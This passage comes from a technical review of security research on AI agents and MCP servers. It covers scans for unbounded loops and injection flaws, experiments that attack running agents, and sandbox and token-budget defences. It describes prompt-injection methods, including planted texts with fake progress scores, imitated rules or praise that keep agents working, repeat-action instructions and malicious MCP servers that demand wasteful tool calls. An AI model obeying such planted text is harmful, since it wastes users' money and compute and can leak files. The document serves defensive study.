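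3. It searches the graph for cycles, which are paths that return to their starting point. It keeps a cycle if the agent can reach it and each trip round can make a costly call or add to stored data. The bisheng code does both.
4. It determines what decides whether the cycle continues, and whether a limit covers the entire cycle. The exit in bisheng depends on `finish_reason`, which comes from the model, so IAL-Scan doesn't count it as a bound.

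If the model calls any tool other than web search, the code also resends the same request, because the inner loop ends without changing the messages and the outer loop runs again.

The graph analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then discarded those that seemed to have a sufficient limit or another reason to be safe, which left 74 findings. Two researchers read the code for each and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, so the precision, or share of findings that were correct, was 91.9%. In the six false alarms, the code had a working limit in a place that is hard to trace, such as a framework's default setting.

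| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, evaluation and nested runs | 5 | 4 |

The first three patterns account for 47 of the 68 failures. LiteRAG, for example, has a retry loop in which the planner prompts the model until it returns a plan that the program can parse and accept. An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar fault in its tool-calling code. When the model returns an empty reply, the code adds a message requesting real output and tries again, so each failure makes the next request longer.

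A confirmed failure here means that two people found no strong bound in the code, whether or not the loop had ever run out of control. The model in bisheng will normally stop after a few searches, so most users may never notice the missing limit. In the bug reports that Khan collected, by contrast, the agents had already overspent.

The count of 68 confirmed failures also depends partly on the language model that filtered the candidates. When the team repeated the analysis twice with the same model, the filter kept 64 of the 68 the first time and 60 the second. Three other models kept between 41 and 54. The graph analysis produced the same 340 candidates every time.

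### Code injection: MCPInspect and VIPER-MCP

The evidence on code injection is more limited. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 server listings from six registries in mid-2025. Their scanner, MCPInspect, analysed code from four of the registries. It uses the program Semgrep to search source code for known dangerous patterns, then checks whether a match belongs to a tool that a model can call.

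MCPInspect flagged 833 servers. One of them, which draws charts, passes the tool argument `vegalite_specification` straight to `eval`. This is the same mistake as evaluating a workflow condition with `eval`. The specification should only describe a chart, so the server should parse it as data.

To measure precision, Li and Gao randomly chose 41 of the 377 flagged servers from the registry mcp.so and read their code. They found four false alarms, which gives a precision of 90.2%. Because the sample is small, the true figure for that registry could be between about 77% and 96%. The sample also mixes code injection with other flaws, such as SQL injection, so it doesn't give a separate precision for code injection.

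The 833 may include duplicates, since the registries overlap. Li and Gao report that 4.4% of servers on mcp.so and 1.2% on another registry, MCP Store, were vulnerable, and suggest that MCP Store checks its listings better. Their explanation is hard to judge from these numbers, partly because the paper describes the totals behind the percentages as counts of extracted tools and then treats them as counts of servers.

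*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a finding only if a test value reaches a dangerous function and has an observable effect. The scanner first follows each tool argument through the code to see whether it can reach such a function without a suitable check. It then starts the server, connects it to a working agent, and gives the agent requests in ordinary language. If the agent doesn't pass the test value to the function, the scanner rewrites the request and tries again.

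VIPER-MCP's scan of 39,884 repositories produced 106 confirmed flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers when the paper appeared. Of those 67, 34 are command injection, in which an argument becomes part of a command for the operating system's shell. Another 24 are path traversal, and nine let an attacker choose which web addresses the server contacts. VIPER-MCP doesn't look for code injection through functions such as `eval`, so its results don't measure how common that is.

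A file path can also lead to command injection. The desktop-automation agent bytebot has a tool that writes a file by inserting the path into a shell command, which runs with administrator rights. Checking that the path stays inside the permitted directory may not be enough, because a file name can contain characters that the shell treats as instructions. The tool should write the file directly or pass the path as a separate argument that no shell interprets.

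The tests with a working agent also revealed an obstacle that isn't visible in source code: models often changed the test values into something more normal. In the server lanhu-mcp, a tool takes a project number from a web address and uses it in a file path without checking that it is a number. The agent kept replacing the test value with an ordinary number, and the scanner needed several rewrites to expose the flaw. These changes may stop some attacks by accident, but a developer can't rely on them.

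Sun and colleagues also tested VIPER-MCP on 130 servers that two experts had judged safe and 130 with known flaws. It raised no false alarms and missed ten of the vulnerable servers, or 7.7%. However, VIPER-MCP itself had found the flaws in 67 of the vulnerable servers. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to flaw types that the scanner doesn't cover, such as SQL injection and code injection, so all ten must be among the 63 servers whose flaws other people had found, which makes the miss rate on those servers about 16%.

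That is still much better than the other two scanners in the comparison did. Cisco's scanner missed 95 of the 130 vulnerable servers and wrongly flagged 32 safe ones. It judges servers mainly by their tool descriptions and settings, and a path error usually doesn't appear in a tool's description.

### Where the 82% figure comes from

*State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025), a report from the security company Endor Labs, studied 10,663 repositories and reported that 82% of MCP servers "use sensitive APIs that require careful security controls". (An API is a set of functions that a program can call.) *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* (Kennedy, 2026), an article on the company's website, says that 82% of 2,614 MCP implementations "use file system operations prone to Path Traversal". Many articles about MCP security repeat the figure as the share of servers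 that are vulnerable to path traversal.

Endor Labs' 82% figure covers servers that call certain file functions. It includes servers that check every path correctly before opening the file. It presumably also includes servers that only read their own settings file, even if no tool argument can affect which file they open.

The claim changed as other sites repeated it:

| Source | What it reports |
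|---|---|
| Kennedy | 82% of 2,614 implementations use file operations prone to path traversal |
| ai-era's *MCP CVEs Q1 2026* | 82% of 2,614 implementations "were vulnerable to path traversal" |
| mcpblog (2026) | 82% of analysed implementations were vulnerable to path traversal |
| Pico (2026), in *MCP Path Traversal* | Roughly 82% of servers with file operations are vulnerable |

The version by Pico, an AI agent that writes for a monitoring product, differs most from the original. Endor Labs measured what share of all the servers use file operations. Pico reported this as the share of vulnerable servers among those that use file operations, and credited it to a website that lists MCP flaws. Among servers that use file operations, Endor Labs' measure would be 100%, so it can't be used to distinguish safe servers from vulnerable ones.

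The description of a second figure has changed in the same way. Kennedy writes that 67% of the implementations use sensitive APIs related to code injection. mcpblog reports that 67% were susceptible to code injection, which the original count doesn't support either.

### Why the rates differ so much

Another scan helps explain the differences by showing how many findings are dropped at each stage of checking. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, gave a language model the code of about 19,000 MCP repositories, and it flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass with the same model removed findings that were obviously made up, leaving just over 15,000. They drew a random sample of 2,287, used a different model to filter it down to 438, and confirmed 93 of those by hand.

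The table puts the confirmed results from all five scans side by side.

| Scan | Confirmed | Out of | Result | What "confirmed" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 150 tool cases | 4,292 servers with static results | 3.5 per 100 servers | The case passed the three-case test |
| Hou and colleagues | 47 projects | 6,549 projects | 0.7% | Two people read the code |
| Sun and colleagues | 106 flaws | 39,884 repositories | 0.27 per 100 repositories | A working agent triggered the flaw |
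| Li and Gao | 37 servers | 41 flagged servers | 90% | The authors read the code |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 93 flaws | 2,287 flagged flaws | 4.1% | The authors read the code |

The last two results are shares of the cases a scanner had already flagged, so they measure the scanner's reliability, not how common the flaws are. They also use different standards. Li and Gao counted a flaw if an argument reached a dangerous function without any check. Oliveira and Fiser also asked whether an attacker would gain anything. They rejected 56% of the 438 cases because the model had ignored the context, for example by reporting that an attacker could write to a database that the tool already let users write to. Li and Gao would probably have counted some of those cases as flaws.

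Oliveira and Fiser estimated that about 770 repositories are vulnerable by multiplying 4.1%, the share of flagged flaws that were real, by 19,000 repositories. The 4.1% should instead be applied to the 15,000 or so flagged flaws, which gives roughly 610 real ones. Those would be in fewer than 610 repositories, because one repository can have several flaws. The 93 confirmed flaws, for example, were in only 68 repositories. The two estimates are close only because the number of flagged flaws happened to be close to the number of repositories.

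The result from Huang and colleagues has the same problem. Their 150 cases are individual tools, and several can belong to one server, so 3.5 per 100 doesn't mean that 3.5% of servers are vulnerable. They also don't report how many candidates they put through the three-case test, so readers can't calculate how many failed it.

Huang and colleagues' rate is still about 13 times that of Sun and colleagues, and several differences between the scans would tend to raise it. Huang and colleagues counted only servers that had started successfully, while Sun and colleagues' 39,884 repositories include some that need outside services and couldn't run during the scan. MCP-FSD also sent the attack directly to the tool, whereas VIPER-MCP had to get a model to pass it on. However, VIPER-MCP looked for two additional types of flaw, which should have raised its count.

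#### Why a confirmed rate is not a prevalence

To estimate how many servers are vulnerable, a researcher would also need to know how many vulnerable ones the scan missed. Suppose a scan covers *N* servers, of which a share *π* is vulnerable. It can test a share *t* of the vulnerable ones, and it detects a share *r* of those it tests. If it raises no false alarms, the number of confirmed servers is

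*K* = *N* × *π* × *t* × *r*, so *π* = *K* / (*N* × *t* × *r*).

The confirmed rate *K*/*N* equals the true share only if *t* and *r* are both 1. For IAL-Scan, the confirmed rate is 47/6,549, or 0.7%. IAL-Scan only reads code, so *t* may be close to 1. If *t* is 1, the true share is 0.8% if IAL-Scan detects 90% of the affected projects and 2.4% if it detects 30%.

A scanner can have high precision and still miss most flaws. If it reports a single flaw across 10,000 servers, and that flaw is real, its precision is 100% even if it missed a thousand others. The share of real flaws that a scanner finds is its recall, *r*. Measuring recall requires a set of projects in which somebody has found every flaw by other means.

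None of the teams had such a set for the projects it scanned. Hou and colleagues came closest by comparing IAL-Scan with two general-purpose methods based on GPT-5.5. Those methods found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed, which suggests a recall of 68/75, or 91%. But the comparison covered only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had found at least one candidate. Nobody searched the other 6,285 for missed failures, so the real recall could be much lower.

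Huang and colleagues report a recall of 99.3% for the part of MCP-FSD that recognises bypassable checks. It correctly labelled 141 of the 142 bypassable checks in a sample of findings that people had also labelled. This shows that MCP-FSD sorts its findings well, but the sample included only flaws it had flagged, so the recall figure doesn't measure how many it missed.

Each scan misses an unknown number of flaws, so the confirmed counts are minimums. At least 47 published agent projects had a loop without an effective bound, and public MCP servers had at least 106 previously unknown flaws. The static findings are more useful to a developer as a list of places to inspect than as a measure of how common such flaws are across the field.

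Even an accurate share of vulnerable servers wouldn't show how many people are at risk. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, 66% of the MCP servers in the Endor Labs study have fewer than 10 stars on GitHub, so many of them may have hardly any users. bytebot has about 11,000 stars, so its single flaw could affect more people than flaws in hundreds of little-used servers.

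## Experiments that attack running agents

A scan of source code can show that a path check is missing or that a loop has no limit. Such a scan usually leaves out the model, which may ignore a hostile instruction or change a dangerous argument. Researchers therefore also build working agents, give them hostile input and record what the agents do. Most of these experiments try to make an agent waste money or computing time, while a few test whether a model will pass a bad path or command to a tool with a known flaw.

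### Making an agent believe its task is unfinished

Many agents stop when the model decides that its work is complete. The model bases that decision on everything in the conversation, including web pages and documents that strangers wrote. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether text in such a page could keep an agent working after it should have stopped. The attacker in their experiment tries only to add steps, not to steal data or change the answer.

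The attacks used ten kinds of hostile text. Some contain an invented progress score that never reaches its target, and some imitate an official rule that requires more checking. Others contain requests to check earlier checks, or praise and encouragement to continue. The 60 test tasks came from GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to search, read files and calculate. Ten texts per task and five runs of each gave 3,000 attacked runs per model.

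The measure was *T*′/*T*, the number of steps under attack divided by the number in a normal run. With the fixed texts, this ratio averaged 2.33 across eight models.

Xu and colleagues then built an automated attacker that adapts its text to the model and the task:

1. It asks the agent four trivial questions, each with and without hostile text, to see which kinds of text lengthen a run most.
2. A language model writes three versions of a hostile text for the real task, and the attacker picks the most promising one.
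3. If the text fails, the attacker studies the agent's reasoning and tries again, up to three times in an episode. It gets 20 episodes for each task.
4. It turns successful texts into templates for later tasks.

The adapted texts multiplied the number of steps by 3.57 on average and by 25 at most. An attack counted as a success if it at least doubled the number of steps, and attacks succeeded for 86.3% of the model and task combinations.

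That percentage overstates the chance that a single planted document will work, because the attacker had up to 60 attempts at each combination and read the agent's reasoning after each failure, which an outsider normally can't do. A real attacker would need a copy of the agent to practise on, which is easy to get for a commercial product but difficult for a company's private workflow. The best fixed strategy for each model succeeded in 71.7% of cases on the first try, although the researchers needed the results of their whole study to know which strategy was best.

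Doubling the steps is also a modest success. In one example, the agent took 24 steps instead of the usual 6 to answer a geography question, then stopped. A limit of 25 turns would not have interrupted it. The adapted attacks used 3.93 times as many tokens on average, so a task that normally costs 10 cents would cost about 39. Xu and colleagues warn of unbounded loops, but they mostly measured longer runs. To do serious financial harm this way, an attacker would need to affect many runs or target an unusually expensive task.

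A simulator, rather than the real web, produced a plausible result for each tool call, so that broken links and changed pages wouldn't affect the step counts. But the simulator may have lengthened some runs. In the geography example, the agent went from site to site looking for a table of distances that none of the simulated pages contained.

### Results by model and by task

The table shows how many times longer the runs became, from the most to the least affected model under fixed texts.

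| Model | Year | Fixed texts | Adapted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 3.50 | 3.87 |
| Grok-4 | 2025 | 3.36 | 4.07 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 3.08 | 3.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 2.08 | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 1.95 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 1.74 | 4.31 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2025 | 1.73 | 3.34 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 1.31 | 2.61 |

Newer models from the same companies have superseded at least the seven models from 2024 and 2025. The paper is also inconsistent about which models were most and least affected. Its text lists GPT-4o as the most affected and Gemini 3 Pro as the least.

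Newer models generally resisted fixed attack texts better than older ones, apart from Grok-4. This pattern was much weaker with adapted texts, and Gemini 3 Pro went from one of the least affected models to the most affected. A developer who tests a model against a published list of attack texts could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

Tasks with answers the agent could check were harder to prolong. Texts that imitated an official rule multiplied the steps by 3.58 on technology questions but only by 1.68 on mathematics. Open-ended questions have no obvious end, so a demand for more research seems reasonable. The evidence for this explanation is limited, because the sample had only eight mathematics and logic tasks. Xu and colleagues also describe scientific research as vulnerable, but their most effective strategy overall, which was praise, worked poorly on science questions.

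If the explanation is right, the invoice workflow has some protection, because a program decides whether a draft passes. Hostile text in an invoice can't make the model redo a draft that the program has accepted, but it could still make the model take many unnecessary steps before submitting a draft.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a separate module check the agent's progress against objective criteria, and that agents keep outside text apart from trusted instructions. They didn't test any defences, and they say nobody has shown whether these ideas would withstand an attacker who knows about them.

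### Repeating an action until the limit

Zhang, Tan and colleagues used a cruder attack in *Breaking Agents* (2024; appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2025). They added an instruction telling the agent to keep repeating its last action. They ran 144 test cases in an emulator, where a language model produces the results that real tools would return.

The added instruction raised the task failure rate from 15.3% to 59.4% for agents based on GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% for GPT-4, and from 10.5% to 88.1% for Claude 2. All three models are now several generations old.

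In the emulator tests, the hostile instruction was part of the user's own request, where an outsider can rarely put it. Zhang and colleagues also built two working agents, one for Gmail and one for CSV files (plain-text tables). An instruction in the user's request made the Gmail agent fail in 90% of tests and the CSV agent in 85%. An instruction in an incoming email worked in 20% of tests, and one in a CSV file never worked.

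A single wrong action was easier to cause from outside. An email telling the Gmail agent to do something unrelated to its task succeeded in 60% of tests.

The agent kept repeating actions until it reached its maximum number of iterations, so a step limit was already ending these loops. The attack still succeeded by the researchers' definition, because the agent hadn't completed its task. A lower limit would have reduced the cost, but the agent still wouldn't have completed the task.

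Zhang and colleagues showed a model each complete request and asked whether it was meant to cause a malfunction. The model flagged only 20% of the requests that contained the looping instruction. A looping instruction may be harder to notice than a request to steal data because repeating an action isn't harmful in itself.

### Making each step more expensive

A step limit gives less protection when the attack makes the individual steps longer. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, turned ordinary MCP servers into malicious ones that waste tokens but still return the right answer:

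1. The agent calls one of the server's tools for a legitimate reason.
2. The server holds back the result, reports that the job is still in progress, and asks for another call with a long and useless argument.
3. The model writes the argument, and the server asks for another.
4. After several calls, the server returns the correct result.

The user sees a correct answer and may not notice anything except the delay and the bill.

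The team tested six models on its own hardware, using 464 queries from two collections of tool-use tasks. Mistral Large had the largest increase, with average output rising from 87 to 57,255 tokens per query, or 658 times as much. The smallest increase was about 66 times. The models usually still completed their tasks. On one collection, Llama 3.3 completed 98.1% of tasks with the honest servers, and under attack its runs were both longer and correct in 96.2% of cases.

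The factor of 658 is large partly because the normal query needed very little text. At $10 per million output tokens, the cost of a query would rise from less than a tenth of a cent to about 57 cents, or about $570,000 for a million such queries.

The attack needed only about six tool calls, so a limit of 25 turns would not have stopped it. The total output can't exceed the number of model replies times the maximum tokens per reply. The experiment allowed 16,384 tokens per reply, so six replies could produce up to 98,304. With a maximum of 1,000, they could produce no more than 6,000. A tool that writes files may need long arguments, so a runtime could set this maximum separately for each tool.

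Zhou and colleagues also tried limits on tool calls and total tokens. These limits capped the cost, but the attack adapted and used most of the remaining allowance. Programs designed to detect suspicious behaviour did worse, flagging fewer than 3% of the attacks. Each long call looked like a necessary part of the task, and the content wasn't offensive or dangerous.

The attack also affected other users of the same machine, slowing an unrelated workload to about half its normal speed. A spending limit for each task wouldn't reveal this, because the other users' tasks would take longer without using more tokens.

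*OTora* describes a related attack that makes a model reason for longer, or use more tools, without making its answer wrong. Limits on how often a user can send requests have the same weakness as step limits. *ThinkTrap* reports an attack that cut a language model service to as little as 1% of its normal capacity while staying far below a limit of ten requests a minute.

### Which attacks a step limit would stop

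*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) presents AgentDoS, a tool that searches for resource problems in an agent's own code. It uses fuzzing, running a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. The tool first analyses how an agent manages a resource from start to finish. A language model then writes requests in ordinary language that should make the agent use too much of that resource. The experiments covered 20 agent applications. Only researchers who pass a review can obtain the prototype, because it could also help attackers.

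A step limit would stop this kind of attack if each step used a little more memory and the limit came early enough. It wouldn't help if a single request made a tool load an enormous file. That tool would need its own limits on file size and memory.

| Experiment | Source of the hostile input | What increases | Effect of a step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Pages and documents the agent reads | Number of steps | Stops the run, but only if the limit is close to normal use |
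| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly the user's request | Repeated actions | Stops the loop, but the task still fails |
| Zhou and colleagues | A malicious MCP server | Calls and output per call | None at 25 turns |
| *Autonomy Comes with Costs* | Requests to the agent | The resource under test | Depends on whether one step can exhaust it |

Chen, Lyu and colleagues also include oversized tool results among these attacks. A step limit only loosely bounds the tokens these results use, because the model processes them again at every later step.

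### Whether models refuse unsafe paths and commands

A missing path check would matter less if models reliably refused unsafe requests. In *MCPSECBENCH*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 17 attacks on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's agent software with GPT-4.1, and Cursor 2.3.29. They first published the benchmark in August 2025 and used newer models in a February 2026 revision.

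In one attack, the researchers connected each system to a server with a known path traversal flaw and requested a file that the server shouldn't have opened. They repeated this 15 times per system.

| System | File read | Refused | Failed for another reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 5 (33.3%) | 1 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Cursor | 4 (26.7%) | 0 | 11 |

The model refused once in 45 attempts across all three systems. Most of the other failures were technical errors, such as looking for the file in the wrong place. These errors prevented the attack by accident, and it might have succeeded with a different file or folder layout.

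The samples are too small to rank the systems. Claude Desktop and Cursor differ by a single trial, and a system that passes all 15 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 20%. None of the 15 attacks on the OpenAI system succeeded at first, but two did after the team added MCIP, a defence that uses a second model to judge tool calls. The defence probably didn't cause these two successes, which suggest that the original result was partly luck.

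The low refusal rate may reflect missing information rather than bad judgment by the models. In one published example, the user asked Cursor to read a README file one directory above the workspace. The request is ordinary, and a model can't recognize it as forbidden without being given the location of the permitted root. The runtime has that location, so it is much better placed to refuse.

Models did better when the request itself looked dangerous, but not consistently. Another attack in the benchmark sent system commands through a server with a command injection flaw. Claude Desktop refused all 15 times, while OpenAI's system and Cursor ran the command every time. Even with MCIP switched on, the attack succeeded in 93.3% of trials on OpenAI's system and in all trials on Cursor. A company that relied on refusals could lose its protection by switching to another model.

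Evidence about unsafe expressions comes mainly from fuzzing. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentFuzz, a tool that writes plain-language requests to reach dangerous functions in an agent's code. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 20 open-source agents, including code injection flaws. In these agents, the model didn't reliably stop hostile text from reaching the function that executed it.

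*ChainFuzzer* (2026) extends this approach to flaws that involve several tools, such as when one tool saves outside text and another later executes it. It adapts its requests to get past the agents' safeguards. It found 365 flaws in 19 of 20 popular agents, and about 83% of the flaws required more than one tool. A model that checks each call separately could miss such a flaw because the first call may look harmless.

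None of these refusal tests covers the models that the leading companies released in the second half of 2026. These models may refuse more often, but they may also be better at carrying out requests that failed for technical reasons in the tests, which would make the missing path check more dangerous.

### From the laboratory to real use

The experiments usually guarantee that the agent receives the hostile text, whereas a real attacker has to get the agent to read it. If the agent reads a hostile page in one run out of 1,000, and each affected run costs 29 cents extra, the average loss is only about 0.03 cents per run. A supplier who emails an invoice has a much better chance of reaching the agent, because the agent's job is to read it. So does the operator of an MCP server that the agent already uses.

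The laboratory tasks were also short. An attack that turns 6 steps into 24 won't necessarily turn 400 into 1,600. A longer task gives the agent more chances to recognise that the task is finished, but also gives an attacker more chances to insert text. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may differ for long tasks, tasks with several tools and agents in commercial use.

The tests of attacks that waste resources mostly ran without anyone watching. A user might stop an agent that repeats the same search, or refuse to approve another call. When an agent runs overnight, nobody is there to step in, so the experiments resemble that situation more closely.

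These differences matter more for estimates of cost than for path checks and evaluators. To estimate its likely loss, a company needs to know how often attacks will reach its agents and how much each one will cost. The experiments measure only the cost per attack, under artificial conditions. For a file tool, one successful read outside the permitted root shows that the model's judgement can't replace the check.

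## Trials of sandboxes, budgets and turn limits

Because checks can fail, runtimes can back them up with a sandbox for files and code, which the operating system enforces, and a budget for loops. In trials from 2025 and 2026, sandboxes added little delay compared with the time a model takes to reply. Budgets and turn limits have a bigger drawback, because tight ones also end runs that would have succeeded.

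### How process isolation works

Process isolation means running the file tool, or the code that evaluates a condition, in a separate process with fewer permissions than its user has. The kernel then checks every attempt to open a file, regardless of any checks in the tool's own code.

Linux has a feature for this called Landlock, and macOS has one called Seatbelt. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a tool that confines an agent's commands on Linux without administrator rights:

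1. The runtime starts a child process, which waits before running any untrusted code.
2. The child installs Landlock rules that list the directories it may read and those it may write. The rules also bind every program the child starts, and none of them can remove the rules.
3. The child installs a filter that blocks dangerous requests to the kernel that Landlock doesn't cover.
4. A supervisor outside the sandbox gets ready to rule on requests whose details matter, such as the destination of a network connection.
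5. The child runs the command.

If Sandlock can't enforce a rule safely, it blocks the operation. It also won't start on Linux versions older than 6.12, which lack some features it needs.

*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) states the guarantee of a similar sandbox exactly. Let *P* be the process and everything it starts, *W* the workspace, *R* a set of read-only directories and *T* a time limit. Then

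writes(*P*) ⊆ *W*, reads(*P*) ⊆ *W* ∪ *R*, net(*P*) = ∅, wall(*P*) ≤ *T*.

Landlock enforces the limits on reading and writing. The sandbox also removes the process's network access. A watchdog kills the whole session, including any background jobs, when time runs out. In the replays by Huang and colleagues, a Seatbelt sandbox contained all 150 confirmed attacks.

n8n now uses a V8 isolate for expressions. An isolate usually runs inside the main process, so the JavaScript engine has to keep an expression away from the rest of the program. Cohen and Fogel accept either isolates or separate processes. They argue that isolation moves the boundary from a language that keeps growing to a kernel that has been hardened for decades. That argument fits separate processes better, since an isolate still depends on the engine.

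### Keeping secrets out of the evaluating process

The damage from a sandbox escape depends on what else is in the process. Retool, which makes software for building internal company applications, disclosed an escape in July 2025. According to Cohen and Fogel, its evaluator, like n8n's, shared a process with the key that encrypts stored credentials.

The separate process they recommend for credentials would accept requests only through a narrow, authenticated interface. In the invoice workflow, the evaluator would receive `score` and `status`, while the separate process would hold the password for the accounts system and make the bookings. An attacker who escaped the evaluator could still try to send booking requests, so the separate process has to check each one.

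Environment variables can undo this separation. Developers often use them to pass API keys to a program, and a child process normally inherits them all. The runtime should start the sandboxed process with only the variables it needs.

### What a sandbox can't stop

Like a path check, a sandbox doesn't prevent misuse of files the agent is allowed to use. If the agent may write to `/srv/invoices`, it can delete every invoice there. If the same process can read the invoices and use the network, hostile text can make the agent send them to a stranger.

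Sandlock offers partial remedies for both problems. A developer can split a task into stages with different permissions, so the stage that reads private data has no network access. The stages exchange data only through a pipe, but Wang and Zheng warn that an attacker who controls one stage can still influence what the next receives. Sandlock can also hold back all file changes until the runtime accepts or discards them. This makes a mistaken deletion reversible if someone checks the changes first, but it doesn't help with an email that has already been sent.

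Sandlock does not protect against flaws in the kernel. It also enforces its memory limit by intercepting requests, which works for buggy code but less well against a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, for hostile users who share a machine.

### Testing a sandbox

A sandbox can also fail because it is misconfigured. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 tests that each attempt something untrusted code might do. Nineteen gather information about the machine and its files, 17 manipulate files and permissions, eight contact the outside world, and seven attempt destructive actions such as filling the disk.

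The tests ran on an installation of Dyff, a platform for assessing AI systems. They largely confirmed that its restrictions worked, but untrusted code could see environment variables that needed further investigation. Successful access isn't always a fault, since a program may legitimately need the time zone or a folder to write to. The operator has to decide what the result of each test should be.

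Wang and Zheng, who developed Sandlock, ran ten checks on it, and all gave the expected results. For example, a program could read a permitted directory but not a forbidden one. These checks show that the basic rules work, but they are weak evidence that Sandlock would stop a skilled attacker.

A faulty test can make a sandbox look safer than it is. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes several such errors in a trial of 94 attack commands. Some commands never reached the agent, one script never ran, and a missing environment variable turned an attack into a "path not found" error. Running each attack without the sandbox first, as Huang and colleagues did, would expose most of these errors. The team behind the 94-command trial tested a copy of its system because the original didn't reliably confine deletions to the workspace. A test suite should therefore try deletion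 as well as reading and writing.

### What isolation costs

Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command on Wang and Zheng's workstation. Running a trivial command in a new Docker container, which gives a program its own file system, took about 44 times as long as running it in Sandlock. Over 200 commands, Sandlock would add about one second and new containers nearly a minute. A runtime can avoid most of the container delay by keeping one container open for the whole task.

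*Airlock* (2026) tested a sandbox around the agent OpenClaw on 12 tasks. The sandbox slowed the average local tool call by 23%, from 1.04 to 1.28 seconds. Disk-heavy tasks showed no change, while calls in network-heavy tasks took 39% longer. Model calls accounted for more than 70% of the total time, so a 23% slowdown in everything else would lengthen a run by at most about 7%.

The delays were also small in a healthcare deployment that used gVisor, a layer that handles a program's requests before they reach the real kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that each new network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, while a model's reply took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Reading files in sequence took 20% to 40% longer, which would matter more for an agent that searches large folders.

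Sandboxes can also use little memory. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each container used about 200 megabytes at its peak, and 512 of them together used 5% of a large server's memory.

These measurements leave out the work of deciding which directories each tool needs. Wang and Zheng tested only a few common build tools in Sandlock, and found that these ran normally once they could access their temporary folders.

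### How often applications ask a person

Some applications ask a person to approve each tool call. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect models to MCP servers. A language model classified the code, and its labels were 96.5% accurate in a manual check of 30 applications.

| Control in the application | Share |
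|---|---|
| Logs at least some MCP activity | 90.8% |
| Lets the user enable or disable servers or tools | 77.2% |
| Waits for approval before a tool runs | 37.2% |
| Has neither an enable/disable control nor an approval step | 20.0% |

In the other 62.8% of applications, the model can run any enabled tool without approval. The most common combination, in 40.0% of applications, had no approval step, only an enable/disable control and logging, which helps an operator investigate an incident but doesn't prevent one.

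The study doesn't show how carefully users read approval prompts or how often they switch them off. It also didn't cover sandboxes, so some applications without approval may have confined their tools in another way. Approval is most useful where a sandbox can't help, such as judging whether an email to a supplier makes sense. If a sandbox handles routine file access, the runtime can request approval only for actions like sending that email.

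### Reserving tokens before each call

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues built a token budget that covers every model call in a task. A trusted program called the host manages the task, and every call passes through a gateway that the agent can't bypass. As with the shared allowance described earlier, before sending a call, the gateway reserves the most tokens it could use, then returns the unused part afterwards. If the gateway can't tell what happened to a call, it keeps the reservation. The gateway also checks each result before releasing it to the agent.

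The gateway keeps a ledger in which five amounts always add up to the task's fixed total, *H*:

*H* = *S* + *P* + *A*ₙₒ𝒹ₑ + *A*ₒᵣ𝒹 + *A*ᵣₑ𝒸

*S* is what the task has spent, and *P* is what the gateway has reserved for calls in progress. The other three are unspent tokens: those granted to individual steps, those not yet granted, and those in a recovery pool. None of the five can be negative, so *S* cannot exceed *H*. This assumes that no call uses more than its reservation, and the gateway ends the run if one does.

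Suppose an invoice has a total of 400,000 tokens. The table shows the ledger in thousands of tokens.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Granted to steps | Not yet granted | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 360 | 40 |
| The drafting step receives its grant | 0 | 0 | 100 | 260 | 40 |
| A model call reserves 36,000 | 0 | 36 | 64 | 260 | 40 |
| The call uses 23,000 | 23 | 0 | 77 | 260 | 40 |

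Each step receives a grant only once, and the host sets the size of the grant based on what normal tasks needed in the past. Restarting or renaming the step doesn't produce another grant. If a step uses up its grant or the gateway detects a loop, the host can attempt a recovery, which draws only on the recovery pool. In the experiments, this pool held 10% of the total and allowed three attempts per task. Nothing refills it, not even a successful attempt. The agent resumes with a new conversation that the host builds from verified facts, without the tool output that the gateway has isolated.

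### Results on normal and attacked tasks

Chen, Lyu and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests in simulated businesses such as an airline and a bank. They used two 2026 models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison agent had the same task steps and overall step limit, but no token ledger or recovery pool.

The defence made little difference to normal tasks. Qwen completed 76% with or without it, and DeepSeek's success rate rose from 83% to 86%. Average token use changed by less than 2% for both models.

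The next table shows Qwen's results at the highest level of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task, without and with the defence | Change in tokens | Task success, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
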